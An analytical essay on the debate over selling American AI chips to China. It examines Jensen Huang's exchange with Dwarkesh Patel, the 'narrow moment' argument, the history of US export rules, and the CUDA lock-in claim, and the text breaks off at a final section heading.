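# The "narrow moment" argument over AI chips for China, and the claim that any compute at all means losing everything

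## AI chips, export rules and the exchange behind the claim

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These chips supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. One argument for the restrictions rests on timing: a short period, perhaps the next few years, will decide the competition in AI, so a rival's access to compute matters most during it. This is the narrow-moment argument. In April 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, put it in a far more extreme form and attributed that form to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing him. (Huang resigned in November 2026 and returned the same month, according to The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (2026).)

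Patel, in *Jensen Huang*, opened the discussion of China by saying that he did not know whether selling chips there was a good idea and that he liked to argue against his guests. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American developer Anthropic had announced a few days earlier but kept from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. Patel argued that American labs reached this capability first because they had more compute, and that Anthropic could use its lead to let American companies fix their software. With more chips, he argued, a Chinese lab might have got there sooner and run far more copies of such a model.

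Huang answered that China already had all the chips it needed to train such a model. Later he told Patel that his argument started from an extreme, that if America gives China "any compute at all in this narrow moment, we will lose everything", and called such extremes childish. Patel rejected the description. He said he was claiming only that any extra compute helps, because a developer with more of it can train a better model, and not that there was some key threshold. Huang then asked him to acknowledge that any extra sale helps the American technology industry. Patel would not, at least where the chips might train or run models capable of cyberattacks.

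The exchange involves two different claims. The threshold claim is that the outcome flips once a rival's compute passes some level, which in Huang's wording is zero. The marginal claim, which is Patel's, is that each extra unit makes the rival somewhat more capable and no level is special. A threshold of zero is easy to refute, since China already has a good deal of compute and the United States has not lost everything. That reply doesn't refute the marginal claim, but the marginal claim also proves less. It establishes that a sale does some harm, but not that the harm is large, or larger than what the seller's country gains. Arguing only against "any compute at all" doesn't settle that policy question.

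The idea of a narrow moment came from Patel, who had spoken a few minutes earlier of a "few critical years", meaning the next few. The zero threshold and the total loss came from Huang. Huang had himself relied on a threshold when he said that China had already passed whatever level of compute the worry about hacking required. He had also argued that if the next few years are critical, the world's AI models ought to be built on American technology during them.

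### What the chips do

An AI model is largely a huge collection of numbers, and computers train and run it by repeatedly multiplying grids of these numbers. AI chips, most of them descended from graphics processors (GPUs), do this faster than general-purpose processors because they carry out a huge number of multiplications at once.

Developers need AI chips for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's numbers until it performs well, and training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, takes a large cluster of chips. Inference is running the finished model, and each answer it produces and each copy working as an agent requires more compute. Training compute affects when a country obtains a capability, while inference compute affects how much of that capability it can use at once. Patel gave the example that a million AI hackers are much more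 dangerous than a thousand. A country could have a model as good as the best American one and still be unable to run it at anything like the American scale.

Many chips can share AI work in parallel, so a larger number of weak chips can partly replace a smaller number of strong ones. Huang relied heavily on this point. China has abundant energy and, he said, fully powered data centres that stand empty, so he saw no reason why its companies should not combine four or ten times as many chips. When Patel observed that Huawei's 910C, a leading Chinese chip, offers about a half to a third of the performance of Nvidia's H200, Huang replied that the Chinese use twice as many.

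That reply depends on the quantity of chips, since each individual chip is admittedly worse. It works only if China can make enough chips, power them all and connect them with links fast enough that they don't spend their time waiting for one another. Patel accepted that China could supply the electricity. Huang pointed out that Huawei is a networking company and has already joined its chips into very large systems with optical links. The two men did not come close to agreeing on how many chips China can manufacture.

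Chipmakers label successive generations of their manufacturing process in nanometres, and a smaller number means finer transistors, which give more computing for the same area and electricity. Patel said Chinese factories are stuck at 7 nanometres while Nvidia is moving to 3, then 2, then 1.6. Huang thought the labels were misleading. He estimated that between Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and its successor Blackwell, the transistors themselves improved by about 75 per cent while the whole system improved fiftyfold, with design, networking and software making up the difference. The comparison shows that a Chinese designer could get a lot more out of old transistors, but Nvidia's engineers make those gains too and also have better transistors.

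Chips are also limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the processor from memory. The processor needs a model's numbers before it can multiply them, so it sits idle if they arrive slowly. The best AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory placed beside the processor. Patel, who said he did not have the figures to hand, thought the newest type might have almost ten times the bandwidth of the older type available to China. Huang's answer was again to join more chips together.

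Both constraints stem from lithography, the step in which a machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose very short wavelength allows the finest patterns. Export controls keep these machines out of China. Patel concluded from this that SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer of advanced chips, would remain at 7 nanometres for years, and he cited estimates that China has a tenth of America's compute. Huang expected Chinese factories to advance regardless, and said that Huawei had shipped millions of chips. But he also said that the United States has a hundred times more compute than anywhere else, which would make the gap ten times wider than Patel described.

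An AI developer's results depend on effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Huang argued that most advances in AI have come from algorithms, and that China's great asset is its researchers, about half of the world's total by his count. Patel countered that good researchers are a reason to expect extra chips to be put to good use, because researchers test their ideas on chips and the leaders of Chinese labs have themselves named compute as their bottleneck.

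### The American rules since 2022

Export controls are government rules that forbid selling listed goods abroad or require a licence to do so. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on chips.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a licence to send China the most powerful chips, goods for its supercomputers, or equipment for factories that make logic chips at about 16 nanometres or below, with a presumption of denial if the factory was Chinese-owned. BIS cited military planning, weapons development and surveillance as its reasons, and did not mention a short, decisive period. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, has offered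 a different explanation, quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). He said the "real cause" was a conclusion in the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

A year later, on 17 October 2023, BIS closed some gaps with *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). BIS dropped the original test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so a powerful chip could no longer escape control because its links were slow. It added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size, to prevent future workarounds. It also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, which had been able to buy through foreign subsidiaries.

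The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, went much further. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the export of some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) and told officials not to enforce it. The administration objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries in the second tier. It did not object to keeping chips from China, and in the same announcement it promised to keep American AI technology away from adversaries.

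On 8 December 2025, however, President Trump said that he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. BIS put the decision into effect in January with *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), which replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, with conditions that include a cap on volume. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August.

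The most recent change, by contrast, tightens the controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, so no chip crossed the Chinese border. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, reports that the rule also requires licences for sales to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and formally removes most of the diffusion rule, eighteen months after its repeal was announced. BIS wrote of advanced computing and military systems in 2022, but of access to "super intelligence" chips in BIS (2026). The new wording is closer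 to the language of the narrow-moment argument, although it does not commit the government to any view about timing.

### Who stands to gain

Nvidia sells the chips. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that its licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and that the company then stopped these shipments without explaining why. Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei supports export controls, competes with Chinese labs that need chips. The Brookings commentary gives the example of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which it rates as similar in coding ability to Anthropic's tools and much cheaper than comparable American models. Huang complained to Patel that the controls sacrifice a whole market "for the benefit of one company", but his own position can be questioned on the same grounds,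 because Nvidia benefits from selling to China. Both companies may still be right about the national interest, but their arguments need to be checked against independent evidence.

### Four questions of fact

It is uncertain whether there is a decisive period and, if so, how near it is. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman wrote in January 2026 that much of chip policy depends on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, or levels off for a long time. The Brookings commentary, published in February, judged that progress had stalled and that looser controls therefore made sense. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than two months later.

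Whether refusing chips leaves China with less compute depends partly on substitution, the replacement of refused American chips by Chinese-made ones. Huang expects this and thinks it is already well advanced. Patel asked him why the replacement should be complete when the Chinese chips are worse. Smuggling also affects how much compute China has. *No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel (Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Huang's questioner) and Sherman (2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China anyway.

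In this dispute, a lead is the number of months by which one country reaches a capability before the other. If Chinese developers can match a new American model within a few months on the compute they already have, by finding better algorithms or training on the American model's outputs, then withholding chips does little to lengthen the lead. If a lack of chips is the main thing holding them back, withholding chips could lengthen it a lot.

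In Patel's example, a lead gave American companies about a month to repair their software before others had the same tool. According to Brookings, some supporters of the earlier controls hoped a lead would mean reaching superintelligence first and, with it, gaining a permanent economic and military advantage. These benefits would justify very different sacrifices, even if the leads that produced them were equally long.

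## The case for refusing chips while a short decisive period lasts

The fullest statements of the narrow-moment argument come from Dario Amodei, in essays and interviews since January 2025; from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that his company published in May; and from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in an article called "Why America Wins". They emphasise different things, but their reasoning rests on the same five premises:

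1. Very capable AI will arrive within a few years.
2. Compute is the main thing holding Chinese developers back.
3. Refusing to sell them American chips will leave them with less compute during those years.
4. With less compute they will take longer to match American models, so the American lead will grow.
5. A lead in those years will have effects that outlast it.

The conclusion is that the United States should refuse to sell China advanced chips for as long as the period lasts.

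The third and fourth premises are essential. If China would end up with as much compute anyway, or if extra compute would bring its models no closer to American ones, refusing chips would cost Nvidia its sales and achieve nothing. The second premise matters because it supports the fourth, but a much weaker version would be enough. It could say only that Chinese developers would do noticeably better with more compute, even if compute isn't their only constraint. This is Patel's marginal claim.

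The first premise is less essential than talk of a narrow moment suggests. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that he would refuse to sell chips even if powerful AI were much further away. He argued that China is determined to build its own chip industry, and that American sales would only give its AI developers a boost in the meantime. In another footnote, however, he wrote that refusal can slow autocracies by a few years at most, because on longer timescales they will make their own chips. The argument therefore depends on the years in which a lead matters most coming before Chinese factories can make up the shortfall. A decisive period in 2035 would meet that condition if Chinese chips were still far behind then.

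Some people hold a much stronger version of the fifth premise than others. In the strongest version, the first country to build sufficiently capable AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give it lasting dominance over all rivals. In the weakest, it gets a month's head start on repairing its software. Even the weakest version supports refusal if America gives up little by refusing. The argument therefore needs another premise, missing from the list, that the longer lead is worth more than whatever America gives up to get it. Amodei addresses this rather briefly, comparing the sale of chips to spread American technology with selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He is assuming the size of the harm, which Huang disputes.

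In January 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell used his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, to break the AI Diffusion Rule down in a similar way, into five bets: that more compute produces more powerful AI, that AI capable of improving itself is close, that export controls work, that BIS has the staff and information to run them, and that the incoming Trump administration would want to. The last three belong to the third premise above, since a refusal has to work in practice to reduce anyone's compute. Farrell thought that if self-improving AI wasn't close, any American advantage would probably matter less and fade sooner.

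### Millions of chips, and when

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* answered people who thought the controls had just failed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to American ones at a lower reported cost, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by about 17 per cent. Amodei replied that the cost of reaching any given level of ability was always falling, he guessed about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek was roughly on this trend. He argued that developers spend the savings on training better models rather than buying fewer chips, so the frontier keeps getting more expensive. DeepSeek also wasn't especially short of chips. It reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had.

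Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared that China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and had a larger industrial base to support them. If China could not get them, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. The United States and its allies might then use their AI to build still better AI and turn a temporary lead into a durable one, though he said it was unclear whether a unipolar world would last.

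The threshold in this argument is millions of chips. Amodei wrote that he did not believe the controls were designed to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion worth of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. On his account, the policy could still be working even if DeepSeek has its 50,000 chips.

The argument depends heavily on when the decisive period comes. Soon after the essay appeared, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that it would come in 2026, in 2027 or at the latest in 2030. He conceded that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but called that delay "almost irrelevant". The AI Futures Project placed the crucial period in 2027 and 2028. It expected Chinese factories to make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stayed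 mediocre, and in the late 2030s if the United States enforced its rules strictly and extended them to more equipment and components. The group accepted that China will be in a strong position if AI does not begin to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s. On its estimates, then, a timing error of only a few years would remove much of the benefit of refusing chips.

### Why more compute should widen a lead

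Huang argued that China's researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by finding better algorithms. The AI Futures Project shares Patel's view that a lack of chips holds researchers back. In its model of AI progress, multiplying the research workforce by a thousand, with every new member as good as the best human researchers, makes progress only 25 times faster. The group argues that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent "barely even registers" by comparison.

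The 25-fold figure comes from a model, and it does not obviously support so strong a conclusion. If every doubling of talent had the same proportional effect, a fourfold advantage would make research nearly twice as fast, which is a large gain when the lead is a few months. Better evidence comes from Chinese developers. Patel cited their complaints, and Anthropic also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

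Anthropic goes further and argues that an advantage in compute compounds. Suppose an American developer has ten times as many chips as its Chinese rival. Researchers test a new training method by training models with it, usually small ones, so the American developer can run far more trials. Amodei calls a successful idea a compute multiplier. A multiplier of two lets a developer get for $5 million a result that used to cost $10 million. He says that frontier companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and very occasionally about 10. If the American developer finds a twofold improvement and its rival does not, its tenfold advantage in chips becomes a twentyfold advantage in effective compute.

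The developer uses that advantage to train a better model. Once models can do research, many copies of the new model propose and run experiments at the same time. The copies also run on chips, so a developer with more chips can run both more copies and more experiments. This research produces the next model, and the process repeats from a larger advantage.

This last part, in which AI helps to build better AI, turns an ordinary advantage in resources into a reason for urgency. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement, and the research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, treats it as central to the current debate over American controls. If AI is already accelerating research, a chip that arrives this year is worth more to a developer than the same chip in five years, because its contribution has longer to compound.

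The process works only if the rival doesn't get the twofold improvement too. The argument's supporters partly contradict one another on this point. The AI Futures Project says that algorithmic secrets leak because companies learn from each other's papers, talk to each other's models and hire each other's staff. It says this is why the big developers in both countries are within about a year of one another, and argues that Chinese talent therefore cannot produce a large Chinese lead in algorithms. But American ideas can also leak to China. If they arrive within months, the twentyfold advantage soon shrinks back to tenfold, and the compute advantage has not compounded.

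Anthropic also wants to stop the leaks. It wants the government to act against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to acquire part of its ability cheaply. Anthropic says Chinese labs do this to American models on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. So the compounding version of the argument requires secrecy as well as a refusal of chips. But the AI Futures Project warns that many researchers would quit if a government isolated them on a secure military base without phones.

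A national advantage in compute also has to reach a single developer to be useful. The AI Futures Project credits the United States with five times China's compute, yet in its scenario China trails by only three to six months through 2028, because many American companies share the American chips. If China pooled most of its chips in one national project, that project would have about 10 per cent of the world's compute. The leading American company would have 15 to 20 per cent, at most about twice as much.

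### What a longer lead would be for

Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that the right policies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expects AI to have begun transforming economies and military power. The policies include stopping smuggling, closing off Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment and restricting distillation.

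In the first of its two scenarios for 2028, the government has done all this. The American lead is 12 to 24 months and growing, so when American labs release a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for advanced AI and secure their computer systems, and other countries join them because they have the best technology. In the second scenario, the government has left the loopholes open and loosened the controls on chips, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China quickly uses them in its economy, armed forces and hacking operations, and Chinese companies sell cheap data centres and adequate models across much of the world.

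The second scenario's gap of a few months is roughly what Anthropic says existed in May 2026. The scenario is alarming because the gap persists while AI becomes far more powerful, and because China is better at adoption, the spread of AI use through its economy and military. Adoption is one of four areas of competition in the paper, along with model quality, global distribution and political stability at home. Anthropic ranks model quality first, but says China could overcome a deficit there by doing better in adoption and distribution. Refusing chips would help in those two areas as well, since running models takes compute, but it would hardly settle them.

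Anthropic also writes that the word "race" can give the false impression that one side will conclusively win, and instead describes "an ongoing contest for advantage". This differs from a common view in Washington. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes American strategy as resting on the idea that whoever finishes first wins a permanent advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites much the same belief as one reason for the Biden administration's controls.

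Anthropic denies that there is a finish line but also writes of a limited period and a "potentially once-in-a-generation opportunity". These positions are consistent if early advantages shape what follows. Amodei defended that view in an interview with Patel early in 2026. He said he did not know whether there would be one critical moment, a few of them or a critical window, but that at some point AI would give one side a large advantage in national security, for instance by letting it see into every computer system. Some negotiation over the new order would follow, and he wanted democracies to enter it in the stronger position. He also said that "the other side is always catching up" and that taking complete control would be wrong.

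A stronger negotiating position is a much more plausible result of an AI lead than permanent dominance, but it is worth less and depends on governments using the lead before it closes. After Amodei published a further essay in September, Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, asked in *The Race to What?* (2026) how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances should count for so little beside it. He called the argument "more asserted than demonstrated". This seems right as an objection to the strongest version of the fifth premise. Amodei describes ways in which a lead could become decisive, such as drone swarms or the detection of nuclear submarines. He says the threats to nuclear deterrence may not be feasible, but that the stakes are too high to take the risk. That is an argument for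 caution, but it is not evidence that a lead of a year or two would have such results.

### Whether a close race makes AI less safe

Amodei also argues that a lead would give the United States time to make AI safe. If the two countries are level at every stage, he told ChinaTalk, neither can risk slowing down, and any proposal for an American safety law meets the objection that China will jump ahead, which he called "absolutely correct". With a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. Anthropic adds that companies in a close race will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing. The case for refusing chips doesn't depend on this argument, but it gives people who worry mainly about unsafe AI a reason to support the controls.

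Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, challenged this argument in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He was not convinced that a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes, and he quoted *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a well-known model of AI races. In the quoted passage, adding teams makes matters worse at low capability, "but at higher capability, the effect is reversed". That result concerns the number of competitors, not the size of a lead, and it holds in only one of the three cases the model covers.

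In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Another number, e, measures enmity. At 0, a team does not mind losing to a rival, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

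In the first case, every team knows every other team's capability, so only the gap between the best team and the second best, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It can then expect a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where e is the level of enmity between teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, and the leader settles at that level, or at complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. With enmity at its maximum of 1, a gap of 0.2 produces an 80 per cent chance of disaster and a gap of 0.5 produces a 50 per cent chance. In this case a bigger lead makes the leader safer, as Anthropic claims, and extra teams always add danger.

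Extra teams also always add danger when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Ding's quotation comes from the remaining case, in which each team knows only its own capability. A team's safety then depends on that capability and not on the size of its lead, which it cannot see. Only weak teams take large risks, and a large field will probably contain at least one strong team, which then wins, so extra teams can reduce the danger. "Higher capability" in the quotation refers to a race in which skill counts for more than risk-taking, not to more advanced AI.

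Ding's other objection, that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on safety, is stronger. The formula Δ/e divides the lead by enmity, so a policy that doubles both makes the leader no safer. There is some sign of this effect. When Amodei repeated his call to withhold chips in September 2026, in an essay that mainly urged the AI industry to slow down, the Chinese government dismissed it, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

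The model presents another difficulty for Anthropic. In it, safety depends on the gap between the first and second teams, and the closest rival of a leading American developer is usually another American developer. Refusing chips to China does not widen that gap. Amodei's answer is that a single law can bind all the American companies, while no law binds both the United States and China. The safety benefit therefore depends on Congress or the states passing suitable laws, and in January 2026 Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even simple proposals. The model by Armstrong and colleagues is also purely theoretical, with no data on how real developers behave. It shows that the claim about close races is coherent, but not how much a year's lead would improve safety.

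### How close the wording comes to "any compute at all"

None of these arguments depends on the claim, which Huang attributed to Patel, that letting China have any compute at all means losing everything. Amodei's essay allows for China having tens of thousands of chips. The AI Futures Project assumes that China has 15 per cent of the world's compute and still expects America to stay ahead. In Anthropic's good scenario, Chinese labs keep building advanced models, a year or two behind.

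Some advocates of refusing chips come close to claiming that any compute at all means losing everything. Anthropic writes that talent, data and algorithms are each "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient", although "insufficient" implies that some amount would be enough. Programmable Mutter quotes an unnamed American official who told the Financial Times that the United States was in a critical window and that "every minute counts". The AI Futures Project comes closest, writing that "small differences in chip sanction enforcement" could decide between total American and total Chinese domination of the future.

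That sentence does say that a small cause could lead to the loss of what Huang calls "everything." But it implies that this would happen only when the two sides are almost level, just as a few hundred votes can decide only a close election. The sentence also goes further than the group's own forecast. Elsewhere in the article, the group says that weak enforcement would leave America with a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030, while strong enforcement would preserve a large lead to 2035 and beyond. Near-parity in 2030 would be a serious loss for anyone who accepts the five premises, but it would fall far short of Chinese domination.

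## The case for selling chips to China

Huang also wants the United States to lead in AI. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He defends selling China good chips that are a generation or two behind the best, arguing that this helps China little and America a great deal. Even if he is wrong about how little the sales help China, they could still be justified if the benefit to America is large enough.

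### What China can do without Nvidia

Huang's most direct answer to the worry about hacking is that it is too late to prevent it by refusing to sell China chips. He told Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview on a "fairly mundane" amount of fairly ordinary compute, and that China has plenty of such compute. Even if China has enough, this doesn't answer Patel's worries about how soon a Chinese lab could build such a model and how many copies it could run. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* sides with Patel, arguing that more compute is always useful to armies, as it is to everyone else.

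Huang would rather reduce the danger by talking. He wants American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for, and thinks that treating China as an enemy gets in the way. ChinaTalk calls this "willfully naïve" and points out that the limits on hacking President Obama negotiated with Xi Jinping lasted perhaps three months. That is a good reason not to rely on talks alone, but Huang may still be right that the present hostility makes talks harder. Jeffrey Ding objects to tighter controls on similar grounds.

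A data centre needs both chips and electricity, and he argues that a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of the other. America is short of power, so Nvidia has to get as much work as it can out of every watt. Where power is nearly free, he says, efficiency matters little and old chips will do. He adds that 7-nanometre chips are "essentially Hopper", and that developers trained most of today's models on Hopper.

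The comparison with Hopper makes the Chinese chips look better than they are. TSMC, Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Hopper on a newer 5-nanometre-class process, and Nvidia's 7-nanometre generation was Ampere, released in 2020. More importantly, cheap power makes inefficient chips affordable to run but doesn't increase their supply. The argument also works only where power is cheap. Huang fears that China will sell its AI hardware across Africa, India and Southeast Asia, but a buyer with an overloaded grid has good reason to prefer Nvidia's chips because they are more efficient.

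### Does refusal build up Huawei?

If Nvidia can't sell in China, Chinese companies will buy Chinese chips. Huang says this gives Huawei the revenue and scale to improve and, later, to compete abroad. On a May 2025 earnings call, he put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad" (quoted in ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). He told Patel that the damage had already begun: Huawei had just had a record year, several Chinese chip companies had gone public, and Nvidia had lost most of its once very large share of the market.

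Patel thought Huang was making two claims that could not both be true: that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were far better, and that Chinese developers would be doing exactly the same things without Nvidia. Huang replied, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have."

Huang is right that there is no strict contradiction, since Chinese companies may prefer Nvidia's chips and still manage with Huawei's, though they may not do as well with them. When Patel pressed him on this, Huang said that Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program and came with a richer set of tools. This hardly helps his case, because a lab whose engineers spend less time struggling with their tools gets more research out of the same number of chips. He then conceded that of course Nvidia would be sending China compute, but said "So what?", since America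 would benefit too. This is the most defensible version of his position, but he still has to show that the chips help America more than they help China.

Whether Nvidia's return would hold Huawei back depends on whether Huawei is currently short of customers or of manufacturing capacity. If it is short of customers, each H200 sold in China replaces a Huawei sale, and China's total compute hardly changes. If it is short of manufacturing capacity, it sells every chip it can make anyway, and each H200 adds to the total. Huang's argument holds only in the first case. Patel was assuming the second when he said that China has so much spare power that any chips it gets will add to its compute.

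The Chinese government has itself been protecting Huawei's market. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August. Each company had an American licence, which James understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200s for which it had licences, and it took a $0.4 billion charge, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

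So Huawei had a sheltered market even while Washington allowed sales. An American refusal to sell shelters it further, but allowing sales does not remove the shelter. The experiment may now be over anyway, since during the 11 days in November when Huang was out of his post, Nvidia announced a halt to shipments. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones: "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

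### The narrow moment turned round

In his most interesting argument, Huang accepts his opponents' premise. Patel had said that China might eventually out-manufacture everyone, but that the next few years were critical. Huang answered that, if so, those are the years when the world's AI models have to be built on the "American tech stack", by which he means American chips and the software written for them.

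Huang did not spell out his reasoning, but most of it can be pieced together from the rest of the interview. By his count, half of the world's AI developers are in China, and China contributes more open models, which anyone can download and run, than any other country. These developers have mostly written for Nvidia's chips, so when a company in Kenya or Indonesia downloads a Chinese model, it runs best on American hardware. If America refuses them chips, they will write for Huawei instead. Countries that adopt their models will then have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware, while American companies keep their closed models on a separate system. Huang therefore told Patel that if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first, it would be "a horrible outcome" for America. And if countries are choosing their AI systems over the next few years, this is the worst time to leave the market.

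The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that hardware choices made now will last, because otherwise America gains only a few years of sales. The second is that America's gains from those choices will outweigh the harm a stronger China could do during the same critical years.

#### How long the lock-in would last

Nvidia's hold on developers comes largely from CUDA, the programming system it has built up over about 20 years. Developers who write for CUDA can use a huge stock of existing code and run their software on several hundred million Nvidia processors, including those in every large cloud service. The number of machines attracts developers, and the software they write attracts more buyers. Developers also have to tune their software to a particular chip to get the best performance from it. Huang said that Nvidia's engineers often double the speed of an AI lab's software,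 even though the lab has good engineers. A developer who moves to another chip has to redo much of that tuning.

Patel doubted that any of this would lock China in. Tesla sold excellent electric cars there and Apple sold excellent phones, but Chinese companies still built successful rivals. Huang replied, "We are not a car." He said people can easily switch car brands but computing systems are hard to replace, citing x86, the design behind most PC processors, and ARM, the one behind most phones.

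This is a good answer to the Tesla example but a weaker one to the Apple example. The iPhone is also a computing platform, with its own developers and much software that runs on nothing else. It kept many Chinese customers but still did not stop Huawei and Xiaomi. The history of x86 also supports Huang's argument less than he suggests. x86 has lasted for more than four decades, mostly because ordinary users and small companies had no reason to leave. But when Apple wanted better chips for its Macs, it moved them from x86 to its own ARM designs within a few years. Large companies with good engineers can leave a platform when they have a strong enough reason, and American export controls have given Chinese companies a very strong reason to do so.

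American AI labs can already use several platforms. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and Patel said that two of the three best models, Claude and Gemini, were arguably trained on TPUs. Huang answered that switching platforms takes a lot of work, that models run best on the hardware they were written for, and that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend". He asked Patel to think instead of users in the Middle East or the developing world, who will use a model as released.

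He has a point about those users, since a small company won't rewrite a model's software to suit a different chip. But lock-in is weak for large AI labs, and the large Chinese labs are the ones that might build the next Mythos. Brookings reports that Zhipu built GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips. Huang could fairly say that he warned about exactly this, but it also shows that years of using Nvidia's software did not prevent a leading Chinese lab from switching.

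Rapid progress in AI would make the problem worse for Huang. Earlier in the interview, Patel suggested that AI should become especially good at writing the small programs that run a chip's core calculations, because a computer can automatically check their correctness and speed. Huang said that Nvidia already uses "a ton of AI" for this. If AI can soon do this work cheaply, moving a model from one chip to another will be much easier, and lock-in will weaken. The next few years are most likely to be decisive if AI improves very fast, so lock-in would be least dependable in the situation that Huang's reversal depends on.

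Patel also asked how Chinese chips would win customers abroad. With Nvidia's transistors so far ahead, a model would have to suit Huawei's chips extraordinarily well to make them the better buy. Huang repeated his point that design and software matter more than transistors. Even if he is right, Nvidia can also adapt to popular Chinese models. Patel said he had enough faith in Nvidia's engineers to expect this, and Huang answered only, "We're going to do our best."

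#### What America would get in return

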